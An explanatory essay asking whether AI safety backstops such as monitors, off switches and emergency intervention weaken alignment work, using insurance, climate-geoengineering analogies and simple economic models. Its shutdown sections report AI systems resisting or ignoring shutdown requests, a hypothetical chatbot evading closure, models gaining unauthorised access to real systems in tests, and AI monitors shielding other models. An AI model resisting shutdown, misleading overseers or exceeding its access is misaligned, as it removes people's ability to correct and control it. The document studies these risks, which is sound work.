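# Do AI safety backstops weaken the effort to align AI in the first place?

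## What a backstop is and why it might reduce alignment work

An AI safety backstop is a measure that limits harm after an AI system fails to do what its developers intended. Alignment is the extent to which the system does what they intend, and alignment work is the research and training that aims at this. The worry is that a backstop reduces alignment work, because there may be less pressure to make the system itself behave well once a company, regulator or funder has something to fall back on.

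A company that sells an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, might have forty researchers working on alignment. Suppose another team then builds a monitor that reads everything the agent does and, in testing, blocks nearly every harmful action. At the next budget meeting, someone could ask why the company still needs forty people to prevent behaviour that the monitor will catch anyway. This is a reasonable question, because the money could pay for a better monitor or for work on another safety problem that nobody is working on.

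Developers would probably keep funding some alignment work however good their monitoring is. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that alignment work matters commercially as well as for safety, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of house-cleaning robots. If developers can't give these robots the right objectives, the robots will probably be impossible to sell at a profit, so they won't end up killing cats in thousands of homes. The alignment work most likely to be cut is therefore work that customers don't notice, such as research on failures that are rare or that only more capable systems would produce.

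### Monitoring, shutdown and emergency intervention

In monitoring, a second system (often another AI model, sometimes a person) checks what an AI system does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the checker a judge. When the judge flags an action, the usual response is to replace it with a safe one, such as an action from a more trusted AI system. Very suspicious behaviour can lead to a detailed audit. Monitoring is a backstop because it has to work when alignment has failed, so researchers in the young field of AI control test it on the assumption that the monitored system is misaligned.

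In the simplest version of shutdown, the operators turn the system off once the judge becomes confident that it is badly misaligned, and replace it with a more trusted one. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) instead proposes giving the AI the goal of shutting itself down and using a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, to keep it from doing so in normal conditions. If the AI becomes able to manipulate people, for example, it should be able to use that ability to escape the sandbox easily and shut itself down. The paper presents this as a failsafe to add to whatever other alignment techniques developers use, and examines when one could prove that adding it does no harm to the rest of the setup. Such a proof would not establish what developers do once they have the failsafe.

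Emergency intervention comes from outside the system's normal operation, when harm has begun or is about to begin. For example, a cloud provider might cut a data centre off from the internet because an agent running there has started breaking into other companies' computers.

### Less alignment work, more dangerous use, higher total risk

Someone who says that a backstop "makes people careless" could mean that developers do less alignment work, that they use the system more dangerously, or that the total risk goes up. One of these claims can be true while another is false, as some made-up numbers for the company above show.

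Suppose that the agent attempts something seriously harmful ten times a year, and that without a monitor all ten attempts succeed. A monitor that catches nine in ten lets one through. If the company then halves its alignment team and harmful attempts double to twenty, customers suffer two incidents a year, which is still far fewer than the ten they suffered without a monitor. Harmful attempts would have to rise more than tenfold before customers were worse off than they were without one. If the monitor caught only half of the attempts, a doubling would be enough to bring incidents back to ten a year.

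Two incidents is still twice as many as one. The right comparison depends on the decision. A regulator considering whether to require monitors should compare two with ten. The people in the budget meeting already have their monitor, so they should compare two with one.

In a second case, the company keeps its alignment team unchanged but uses the agent differently. Because it has the monitor, it lets the agent make bank transfers and run overnight with nobody watching. Harmful attempts rise from 10 to 120, and 12 get through, which is more than before the company had the monitor.

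The arithmetic is crude because it treats all incidents as equally bad and assumes that the monitor still catches nine in ten as the agent becomes less aligned. That assumption is doubtful if a less aligned agent also tries harder to get past the monitor. But the arithmetic does show that less alignment work doesn't by itself mean more risk. Reynolds (2015), in *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation*, reaches the same conclusion about the climate from the basic economics of substitutes, arguing that if a new measure does part of an old one's job, doing less of the old one can leave people and the environment better off on balance.

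The bank transfers are a case of risk compensation, which means using a system more dangerously because someone has made it safer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI can learn from earlier technological disasters, repeats the stock example, that drivers with seat belts may drive more dangerously until they are back at the level of risk they tolerate. Adjusting to risk can also protect people, because they use a technology less when it is unsafe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* observes that if nobody could build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would mostly not fly.

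The strength of the effect varies a good deal. Lin (2013), in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, cites a review that found risk compensation after some safety measures and none after others. The effect depends partly on how visible the measure is and how much it changes people's sense of the risk. The executives who decide where to deploy an agent are likely to have paid for its monitor and seen the test results, so the monitor is highly visible to them and strongly affects their sense of the risk.

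### Moral hazard in insurance

The worry about fallbacks is usually called moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone or something else will bear the consequences. The term comes from insurance. For example, a shopkeeper with theft cover might leave the front door unlocked. This need not be immoral. The economist Mark Pauly wrote in 1968 that when patients seek more care once they have insurance, it is a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior", as quoted by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

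According to Lin, a legal scholar, the prediction holds only if the insured person responds rationally to incentives, controls how much care to take, and regards the payout as making up for the loss. When one of these conditions fails, the effect tends to shrink. One study of compulsory car insurance found that traffic deaths rose by 2 percent for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. Other studies found weaker effects, and the usual explanation is that no payout fully compensates a driver for a serious injury. In workers' compensation, higher benefits are associated with longer claims and more reported accidents, but not necessarily with more actual injuries, apparently because employers with bad safety records pay higher premiums.

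An AI company clearly controls how much care it takes, since it sets its own alignment budget. It is less clear whether a backstop covers the company's losses when alignment fails. A monitor prevents some harm but doesn't compensate for the harm it misses, which can still bring a public backlash, new regulation and heavy costs for the developer. The company therefore still has some reason to keep aligning its systems, though a weaker one if most of the damage would fall on other people.

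### Solar geoengineering and emissions cuts

Climate researchers have argued for more than two decades about whether a fallback weakens the effort to cut greenhouse gas emissions, which is the main remedy for climate change. The fallback is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example with tiny particles that aircraft spray into the upper atmosphere. It would work fast and it looks cheap. In a review of the field, Keith (2000) put the cost of such particles at under $1 per ton of carbon offset, compared with $100 to $500 per ton for cutting emissions by more than about half, but warned that the figures were highly uncertain.

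The spraying doesn't remove the greenhouse gas, so the oceans keep getting more acidic. Rainfall may also shift, with particular concern about the Asian and African monsoons. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had held back would arrive quickly, which researchers call termination shock. A monitor on a misaligned AI system is similar because it removes the symptom without fixing the cause.

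Keith asked whether "mere knowledge" of a cheap and safe geoengineering method would weaken the political will to cut emissions. If it would, the harm could begin before anyone used the method. Policy analysts were already arguing over whether public reports should mention geoengineering at all, because some feared that politicians would take it too seriously and delay cutting emissions.

Keith also recognized that a fallback can be both the right choice and a hazard. In his example, countries have signed a binding agreement to keep carbon dioxide from peaking above 600 parts per million and then bring it below 450 by a fixed date. The climate turns out to be more sensitive, and the cuts more expensive, than they expected, and the coalition behind the agreement is barely strong enough to sustain it. Someone then proposes a temporary sunshade in space to limit the damage around the peak. Even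 if the sunshade is the best policy, governments may treat it as permission to retreat from the cuts they promised.

The same review borrows a term from energy modelling, where a "backstop technology" can supply unlimited energy at a fixed and usually high price. Keith's fallback generalises the idea. It is valuable partly because it lets people adopt a moderate response with more confidence, knowing they have something in reserve if that response proves too weak. This is very close to what critics fear. Whether doing a bit less for now is prudent or negligent depends on whether the reserve would work.

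### The quarrel over the term

Several of the people who take this worry seriously dislike the name "moral hazard". Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, call it a "misnomer" for what they see as simple crowding out, in which solar geoengineering replaces some emissions cuts. They are sure that the effect is real, and equally sure that it doesn't justify refusing to do the research. They object partly to the name's tone, because the word "moral" makes any trade-off between geoengineering and emissions cuts look like a failing.

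Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, give the more technical reason why they think "risk compensation" fits many technical fixes better than "moral hazard". Insurance involves two parties, and the insurer bears the loss that the customer's carelessness causes. Many technical fixes involve only one party. For example, the person who decides to use a condom also decides what risks to take. Lin agrees that the analogy with insurance is imperfect, because the public that might sponsor geoengineering overlaps with the public that might relax its efforts to cut emissions, but keeps "moral hazard" as shorthand. Wagner and Zizzamia concede that the situation moves back towards ordinary moral hazard once a government provides the fix for everybody else.

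Loose use of the phrase "moral hazard" has made all this worse. *What do we mean when we talk about the moral hazard of geoengineering?*, a survey of the literature, identifies at least eight senses of the phrase. Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, quote an insurance writer who found "rather a jumble of ideas" in it as early as 1885.

These distinctions are worth keeping for AI because each case involves different people. If the company in the budget meeting builds its own monitor and trims its own alignment team, one decision-maker is trading one safety measure for another. If a government institute builds the emergency response and companies then do less alignment work, one party's safety effort has led another to make less, which is the sense of crowding out that matters most to a funder or regulator. If companies do less because the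 public will bear the losses when something goes wrong, that is moral hazard in the full insurance sense.

Jebari and colleagues want to drop the moral hazard frame altogether. They argue that talk of moral hazard wrongly suggests that geoengineering could replace emissions cuts, and so encourages the very substitution it warns about. They also say that policymakers, unlike insurers, have other tools, since a government can pair the fallback with measures that keep emissions cuts in place. This contrast is overdrawn, because insurers do much the same when they monitor their customers or charge careless ones more. Even so, proving that a fallback reduces the main effort doesn't settle whether to build it, because that also depends on how large the reduction is and what else is done about it.

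### Earlier technical fixes

Critics raised this objection to other technologies before geoengineering. Wagner and Zizzamia trace it through American environmental history and give a central place to Alvin Weinberg, the nuclear physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In a 1966 speech, Weinberg asked whether technology could replace social engineering. For example, instead of persuading people to use less water, one could build nuclear plants to desalinate seawater. Weinberg imagined a "social engineer" who finds this approach shortsighted and "downright immoral", which is more or less what environmentalists later said about geoengineering. He allowed that technical fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and that at best they buy time.

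Wagner and Zizzamia find two complaints mixed together in this history, that the fix distracts from the real work and that it props up a social order the critic wants to change anyway. Someone with the second complaint would object even to a fix that distracted nobody. Something similar may happen with AI. A person who opposes building very capable systems at all has a reason to dislike any backstop that makes building them look acceptable. That reason deserves consideration, but it isn't evidence about how backstops affect alignment budgets.

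The closest precedent is adaptation to climate change, such as building sea walls and planting hardier crops. In the 1990s many policymakers avoided the subject because they feared it would weaken support for emissions cuts, and Al Gore, then a US senator, called adaptation "a kind of laziness" in 1992. Today it is an ordinary part of climate policy. Lin shows why this doesn't prove the fear was baseless. Policymakers kept adaptation out of consideration for most of the decade, so there is little data on what it would have done, and emissions cuts stalled anyway.

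Wagner and Zizzamia suggest that the effect could even be the opposite. People who hear that scientists are seriously considering spraying particles into the stratosphere may conclude that the climate problem is worse than they had thought, and demand more emissions cuts. Lin doubts this, because the prospect of flooded coastlines didn't lead people to demand them. The history doesn't settle the disagreement, but it does show that people raise the objection against nearly every technical fix, which is a reason to ask for evidence each time.

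### What would count as evidence

To show that a backstop weakens alignment work, one has to show that developers do less of it than they would have done without the backstop, and it is hard to know what they would have done. Lin writes that, in the case of climate, nobody can observe the emissions policy a country would have adopted without a geoengineering project, and that data from a project already under way would come too late to be of much use. Surveys are easier to run but can fail to measure this effect. When the US Government Accountability Office asked Americans about geoengineering, it found about as much support for developing it as for technologies that reduce fossil fuel use. It suggested that people were unlikely to see one as a substitute for the other, but the survey had not asked them to trade one off against the other.

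The most persuasive evidence from AI companies would be a fall in alignment staff, money or computing time at companies that adopt a strong monitor, with no such fall at similar companies that don't. Internal documents showing that the monitor was the reason would help rule out a bad financial year as the cause. Researchers could also run an experiment in which they tell half of a group of decision-makers about a reliable monitor, tell the other half nothing, and compare the safety budgets they draw up. This would provide the missing comparison, but the decisions would involve no real money.

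A fall in alignment's share of the safety budget would not prove much about whether alignment work had weakened, because a company could double its alignment spending while tripling its safety spending overall. Studies that start measuring at deployment could also miss a real cut. If knowing about a fallback is enough to change behaviour, as Keith feared, a company may cut alignment work while it is still planning the monitor.

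To show that total risk has risen, one would also need to know how often the system misbehaves after the cut in alignment work, how much of that misbehavior the backstop misses, and what new jobs the company has given the system since.

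## Deciding whether the backstop can replace alignment or depends on it

The company in the budget meeting can sensibly cut alignment work only where the monitor does the same job. Economists call two things substitutes if having more of one makes adding to the other less valuable, and complements if it makes adding to the other more valuable. Safety measures can be either. Suppose some alignment work prevents one harmful attempt a year. That work prevents one incident a year if there is no monitor, but only about one every ten years if a monitor already catches nine attempts in ten, so in this case the monitor is a substitute for alignment work.

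An off switch can depend on alignment rather than replace it. If a badly aligned agent would disable its switch and a well-aligned one would leave it alone, better alignment makes the switch more useful. Alignment and the switch are then complements, and a company that cuts its alignment team because it has a switch also makes the switch less reliable.

### Why an AI system might avoid shutdown

Operators can switch off many AI systems whether or not those systems are aligned. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that can't predict or prevent a shutdown. Shutdown becomes difficult when a system is pursuing a goal and can both predict and prevent being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Such a system doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown,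 because staying on is a step towards almost any goal.

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why this is hard. Under fairly mild conditions, an agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly. Agents that distinguish between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have such a preference. Patient agents will also accept a loss now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

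For example, imagine an agent whose only goal is to make money. It expects to make $100 if it stays on and nothing if someone presses its shutdown button. If the chance of a press is one half, leaving the button alone is worth $50 on average. If the agent could spend $5 to cut that chance to one in ten, interfering would be worth $90 minus $5, or $85, so it would interfere. An agent that valued later money at a tenth of its amount would value the lower chance of a press at only $4 and wouldn't spend the $5, but such impatience would also make it bad at any job that takes a week.

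*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a post on the subject, explains why a useful agent can't simply be made indifferent to the shutdown button. A useful agent must prefer good work to mediocre work. If it were indifferent between shutdown and good work, and between shutdown and mediocre work, it would also have to be indifferent between good and mediocre work. The agent therefore needs incomplete preferences, meaning that it ranks some pairs of outcomes but not others. One approach is to train agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, so that they have no reason to prolong their own operation. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that this has worked well in simple grid games, but objects that it makes agents less useful, because an agent that could collect far more coins in a longer game will still choose the short game about half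 the time.

### What accepting shutdown requires

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formally define a system that accepts shutdown, using the conditions of obedience, vigilance and caution. Obedience means that the system and any AI systems it has created always shut down on request. Vigilance means that the human overseer requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect continuing to be worse than stopping. Caution means that stopping the system does no harm on average, so the system can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

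Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all these conditions does its user no harm on average. The overseer asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the system stops. In every other case, continuing is at least as good. The result is therefore at least as good on average as stopping every time, which the caution condition ensures is harmless.

Their example is a chatbot whose developers trained it to keep people talking. It could break obedience by opening a new chat window when the user closes the old one. It could undermine vigilance by steering the conversation so that the user never wants to leave. Operators who can cut the power can enforce obedience from outside, but that ability doesn't help an overseer whom the system has misled into leaving it on. Caution depends heavily on how the system is deployed. If a company's agent runs the payroll and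 nobody else knows how to pay the staff, stopping it does harm even if it obeys at once.

One proposal for making an AI system obedient is to make it uncertain about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot treats a person's decision to press the switch as evidence about the right objective. Suppose the robot sees a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting without asking is worth +2 on average. Waiting for someone who stops only bad plans is worth +6, so the robot has a reason to keep the switch working. But if the person judges wrongly more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by acting alone. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI agent might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn what the person actually prefers. The robot also has to be trying to benefit the person,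 and alignment work has to achieve that.

### How current models respond to shutdown requests

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded computer tasks and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from a trusted operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had verified the request. A common explanation in the models' responses was that the task came first.

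The signature check made a large difference. In a smaller set of runs without it, Qwen's failure rate on the command-line tasks was 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%. The researchers also planted unauthorised shutdown requests in files that the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro shut down in response to 26 of 32 requests, and Fable 5 in response to only one. An off switch that relies on the model to stop itself therefore needs a reliable way to show the model who is pressing it. These rates don't apply to an operator who can end the program from outside.

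Earlier results looked more alarming. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a follow-up to an earlier version of this work, found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance, which suggests that conflicting instructions had confused the models. This is good news, because rewriting instructions is much easier than removing a drive to survive, but an off switch may still fail when the instructions are ambiguous.

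Thorstad thinks the theoretical case for shutdown resistance is weaker than it looks, at least for catastrophes. Thornley's theorems concern what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop gives the agent new evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about human preferences may then prefer to stop. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that "does not always do what I want, but he will not eat me". The argument is a good reason to doubt that dependable shutdown requires perfect alignment. It doesn't show that a shutdown switch can replace alignment, because such an agent stops only if it cares enough about what people want.

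### Giving an AI the goal of shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI system its own shutdown as its only final goal, and then making it hard for the system to shut itself down. For example, developers who worry that a system will learn to hack could lock its shutdown button behind a cryptographic code. A system that can't break the code can earn access to the button by doing useful tasks. If it learns to break the code, it shuts itself down.

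Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is also an easier goal to define and reward in training than something like human flourishing. A system that reaches this goal can't do anything afterwards, whereas one with the goal of making a thousand paperclips might keep gathering resources to become more certain that it had succeeded.

An obvious objection is that the system would manipulate people into switching it off. An AI that should be drawing cute animals might produce disturbing pictures until its users gave up. Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a fault in the obstacles to shutdown, which developers can correct before trying again. For instance, they suggest making shutdown slow, so that misbehaving is a worse way for the system to reach its goal than doing the work. This answer is reasonable for a system that draws animals, but less reassuring for one that controls a power grid,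 which could do serious damage before anyone switched it off.

There is also a cost in usefulness. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) makes the point that an agent seeking shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful if it shuts down instead of working. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* tries to avoid this by adding a secondary objective for the system to pursue when it can't reach the button. The paper sketches a proof that developers using this method would never build a dangerous system, on these assumptions:

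- Any dangerous system would have more than enough ability to escape the sandbox and reach the button.
- Before building a dangerous system, developers test a less capable one that can already escape.
- The less capable system does in fact escape and shut itself down immediately.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

The assumption that the system shuts itself down immediately depends on alignment, because training might produce a system that seems to seek shutdown in tests but pursues something else afterwards. Giving an AI the goal of shutdown would therefore make the alignment target simpler, but developers would still have to instil that goal. The assumption that people stop is doubtful for commercial reasons, because a company whose agent keeps switching itself off may just strengthen the sandbox and restart the agent. The paper says that the method shouldn't "detract from work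 on other methods to keep AI safe".

### What monitoring needs

Of the three kinds of backstop, monitoring comes closest to replacing alignment work, because it can stop a harmful action whatever caused it. It doesn't need the monitored system's cooperation, but the system's misbehaviour has to be recognisable and rare enough for the staff to keep up. Staff who can investigate 30 alerts a day can handle a monitor that raises 20, but if alignment gets worse and alerts triple, they can investigate only half of them.

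Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. It blocks the flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who then has to understand what happened. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people are bad at overseeing AI because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones. The evidence concerns people who receive advice from AI rather than people who review alerts, but a reviewer could easily make the same mistake.

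Monitoring also depends on staff knowing what the system is connected to. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Staff who believe a system is offline have little reason to look for attacks on outside computers.

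If the monitor is an AI model, it needs to be aligned too. Case studies from Anthropic cover failures such as a model protecting another model or mislabelling a transcript, and a monitor that did either would let harmful actions through. A company that relies on an AI monitor can move some of its alignment researchers from the agent to the monitor, but it still needs them.

### What emergency intervention needs

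An emergency response can work without the AI system's cooperation, but only if people can still reach the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says an off switch depends on people being able to identify the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and stop it without creating a greater hazard. It also distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. A cloud provider that disconnects a data centre stops the agent running there, but doesn't recall payments the agent has already sent or stop other companies' agents from acting on its instructions. The provider may also hesitate to disconnect a data centre that holds a hospital's patient records.

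Someone must have the authority to act, and who that would be is far from settled for the largest emergencies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions who should control a national or international off switch, when they should use it, and how widely AI could spread before the switch became infeasible. The switch would also need protection from hackers and from misaligned AI systems that might use it against other AI.

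The ability to respond quickly can reduce the harm from a failure, which is a reason to build it, but it doesn't make the next failure less likely.

### When alignment and the backstop fail together

The case for replacing alignment work with a monitor depends on the two failing for different reasons. Suppose alignment fails on 10% of risky tasks and the monitor fails on 10%. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1% of them. If the failures all have the same cause, both can fail on the same 10%, in which case the monitor adds no protection.

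Even a partial overlap between the agent's failures and the monitor's can remove much of the benefit. Suppose each fails on 10% of risky tasks, and one risky task in twenty is so technical that neither the agent's trainers nor the monitor can tell good work from sabotage. If the agent and the monitor both fail on all of these technical tasks, the joint failure rate is at least 5%. The company wouldn't discover this by testing them separately, because each would still succeed 90% of the time. It would be better off with a monitor that missed 20% of failures for unrelated reasons, since the joint rate would then be 2%.

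*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to alignment techniques. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. To see how much the failures of real techniques overlap, the paper checks seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, including a sudden jump in AI capabilities, collusion between AI systems, and a model that pretends to be aligned during training.

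The techniques that are easiest to use have the most failure conditions in common. Developers can train a model on human ratings of its answers, on ratings from another AI, or by having a weaker supervisor teach a stronger model. In Dung and Mai's table, AI ratings and weaker supervisors are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and human ratings to five of those six. A company that used all three methods would have much less protection than it would from three methods that fail under different conditions.

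Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The only clear weakness the two share in the table is that a model may generalise from its alignment training in dangerous ways. However, Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system that used debate, so the combination is still mostly an idea.

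The comparison is exploratory and rests on the two researchers' judgement. It gives no probabilities, so it can't be used to calculate a joint failure rate. The table and the text are also inconsistent about whether deception and collusion are weaknesses of iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems.

Dung and Mai leave monitoring out of the comparison but consider it a promising addition because it works so differently from training. That is plausible for a monitor that follows simple fixed rules, such as blocking every bank transfer above a certain amount. An AI monitor that learned from human ratings would probably share some of the agent's weaknesses, especially on work that the raters couldn't judge. Before the company in the budget meeting cuts alignment work because its monitor has a 90% success rate, it should check whether that rate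 holds on the tasks where alignment is most likely to fail.

| Backstop | Where it can replace alignment work | Where it needs alignment work | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Systems that can't interfere with the switch or mislead the people who control it | Systems that can do either | Mostly a complement for capable systems |
| Monitoring | Harmful actions that the monitor can recognise and block | Keeping alerts manageable, preventing harm the monitor can't recognise, and making an AI monitor trustworthy | A partial substitute |
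| Emergency intervention | Limiting the damage from systems that responders can still reach | Keeping emergencies rare and systems within reach | A weak substitute |

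## Calculating how a developer would respond

A monitor that prevents some of the same harm as alignment gives a company some reason to do less alignment work and a reason to use its AI agent for riskier jobs. Simple economic models show how large these responses would be if the company weighed costs and benefits consistently. In some of them, the response makes the outcome no better, or even worse, than it would be without the backstop. These models can't predict what a particular company will do, but they show which facts about the company matter most.

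### How much alignment work a company would cut

Suppose a company adds the cost of its alignment work to the harm it expects to pay for, and chooses the amount of alignment work that makes the total as small as possible. The formula below is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

Total cost = (1 − b) × L × e^(−A) + c × A

- A is the amount of alignment work, and e^(−A) is the chance that alignment fails. Every 2.3 units of work cut this chance to a tenth.
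- b is the chance that the backstop catches a failure.
- L is what the company loses if a failure gets past the backstop.
- c is the cost of one unit of alignment work.

Extra alignment work saves the company money at a rate of (1 − b) × L × e^(−A) per unit and costs c per unit, so the company adds work until the two are equal. At that point, the chance that harm gets past both alignment and the backstop, (1 − b) × e^(−A), equals c/L. That chance doesn't depend on the catch rate b, so a better backstop doesn't reduce it.

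With L = 100 and c = 1, a company without a backstop does 4.6 units of alignment work and its alignment fails 1% of the time, so the risk is 1%. A company whose backstop catches 90% of failures does only 2.3 units. Its alignment fails 10% of the time and the backstop misses a tenth of those failures, so the risk is still 1%. The backstop lowers the company's total cost from 5.6 to 3.3 but doesn't reduce the risk to the public.

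A company that overestimates its backstop can end up with more risk than if it had none. If it believes the backstop catches 90% of failures but it actually catches 50%, the company still does 2.3 units of alignment work, and half of the failures get through. The risk is then 5%, five times the risk without a backstop. Overestimating is easy if the monitor does worst on the same tasks where alignment fails. A company that believes its backstop catches 50% of failures when it actually catches 90% does 3.9 units of work, and its risk is only 0.2%.

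The exact cancellation depends on how quickly failures increase when the company cuts alignment work. In the formula, halving the work from 4.6 to 2.3 units makes failures ten times as common. In the budget meeting example, halving the alignment team only doubled harmful attempts, and customers were still much safer with the monitor than without it.

Suppose instead that the chance of failure is 1/(1 + A), so that each halving of the risk takes more work than the last. The company then does 9 units of alignment work without a backstop and about 2.2 with one that catches 90% of failures. It cuts its alignment work by about three quarters, yet the risk falls from 10% to 3.2%. If alignment work becomes more productive as it accumulates, for example because a method needs years of development before it prevents many failures, the company's response to a backstop can leave the risk higher than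 before.

### When there is nothing left to cut

In the original formula, the company stops alignment work once the backstop catches 99% of failures. After that it has no alignment work left to cut, so any further improvement to the backstop reduces risk. A backstop that catches 99.9% brings the risk down to 0.1%. A backstop also reduces risk when it catches a failure that the company was never working on. If nobody at the company studies a rare kind of sabotage, a monitor for it can't take researchers away from the problem.

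Customers can also limit how much a developer cuts alignment work. If they won't buy an agent that has had less than 3 units of it, a backstop that catches 90% halves the risk, to 0.5%. A legal minimum would have the same effect.

A backstop might also make alignment work more productive. For example, researchers could use a monitor's records to find exactly which situations lead the agent to misbehave. If each unit of work then achieved as much as two did before, the company with the 90% backstop would do only 1.5 units instead of 2.3, but failures would still fall from 10% to 5%, which would reduce the risk to 0.5%.

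An off switch that a badly aligned system might disable gives a different result. Suppose the switch works 90% of the time when alignment is nearly perfect, but only 81% of the time when alignment fails one time in ten. A company that accounts for this does about 3 units of alignment work, because the work now also protects the switch, and its risk falls to about 0.8%. A company that assumes the switch works 90% of the time regardless of alignment does 2.3 units and runs a risk of 1.9%. The switch's dependence on alignment gives a company a reason to keep aligning the system only if the company understands that dependence.

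### Who bears the loss

The risk equals c/L, so it depends heavily on how much of the loss the company bears. If other people bear nine tenths of the loss, L is 10 instead of 100 and the risk is 10%. Adding the 90% backstop leaves the risk at 10%, because the company then stops alignment work completely.

This also separates crowding out from moral hazard in the insurance sense. If a government promises to cover half of the company's losses, L falls from 100 to 50 and the risk doubles to 2%, although the promise does nothing to catch failures. A government response team that stops some of the harm, by contrast, offsets at least part of the cut in alignment. A funder who fears that a backstop will weaken alignment should therefore ask who pays for the losses when the backstop misses a failure.

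### When a safer system leads to riskier use

Besides cutting alignment work, the company could build a more capable agent or give the existing one more dangerous jobs. In *notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell calculates how far an AI lab would go. In his model, the lab chooses C, which measures how capable its AI is and how widely the lab uses it. S is the amount of safety work others have already done. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The outcome is worth zero to the lab if there is a catastrophe and C + k if there isn't, where k is the value of life without the AI.

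The lab therefore chooses C to make (C + k) × e^(−C/S) as large as possible. As C increases, the payoff grows at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and the chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab stops where the two rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is no larger than k, it chooses C = 0, because even a weak AI would put too much at risk. If S is larger than k, the chance of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)), which falls as S rises if k is positive. The table uses k = 1.

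| Safety work (S) | Capability the lab chooses (C) | Survival | Survival if C can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |

Without a limit on C, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, even though the lab is making no mistake. The lab's expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.9 as S goes from 1 to 4.

Trammell explains this by comparing safety work to a price cut on capability. When S doubles from 2 to 4, the lab could double C from 1 to 2 and face the same risk as before. But each extra unit of capability now reduces the chance of survival by half as much, so the lab raises C until its whole payoff, C + k, has doubled from 2 to 4. Because k stays at 1, C triples from 1 to 3. If the lab thought life without AI was no better than a catastrophe, k would be zero and survival would be 37% however much safety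 work anyone did. Only a lab that thought life without AI was worse than a catastrophe would let the risk fall as safety work increased.

The result changes if the lab can gain only so much from more capability. With C capped at 3, the lab reaches the cap when S is 4 and can't respond to further safety work, so survival recovers to 61% when S is 6 and 74% when S is 10. Flying seems to have followed this path. Safer aircraft led to many more flights and therefore more crashes, but airlines now have little to gain from flying recklessly, so further improvements mostly save lives.

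Compensation is therefore likely to be strongest where fear of an accident holds people back the most. Trammell suggests that this explains why the evidence for compensation is especially strong in NASCAR racing, where driving slightly faster can win the race. He also notes that heroin kills fewer people than alcohol because far fewer people use it. If heroin became as safe as alcohol, it might become more popular and eventually kill more people than alcohol.

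### How far the result depends on the formula

Trammell says that his results also hold if the chance of survival is S/(C + S), but this is only partly true. With that formula, a lab with k = 1 wants as much capability as it can get once S exceeds 1. If C can't exceed 3, the chance of survival drops at that point from 100% to 25%, then rises to 40% when S is 2, 57% when S is 4 and 77% when S is 10. More safety work therefore does harm only at the point where it leads the lab to start using its AI, and it only helps if the lab is already using its AI as much as it can.

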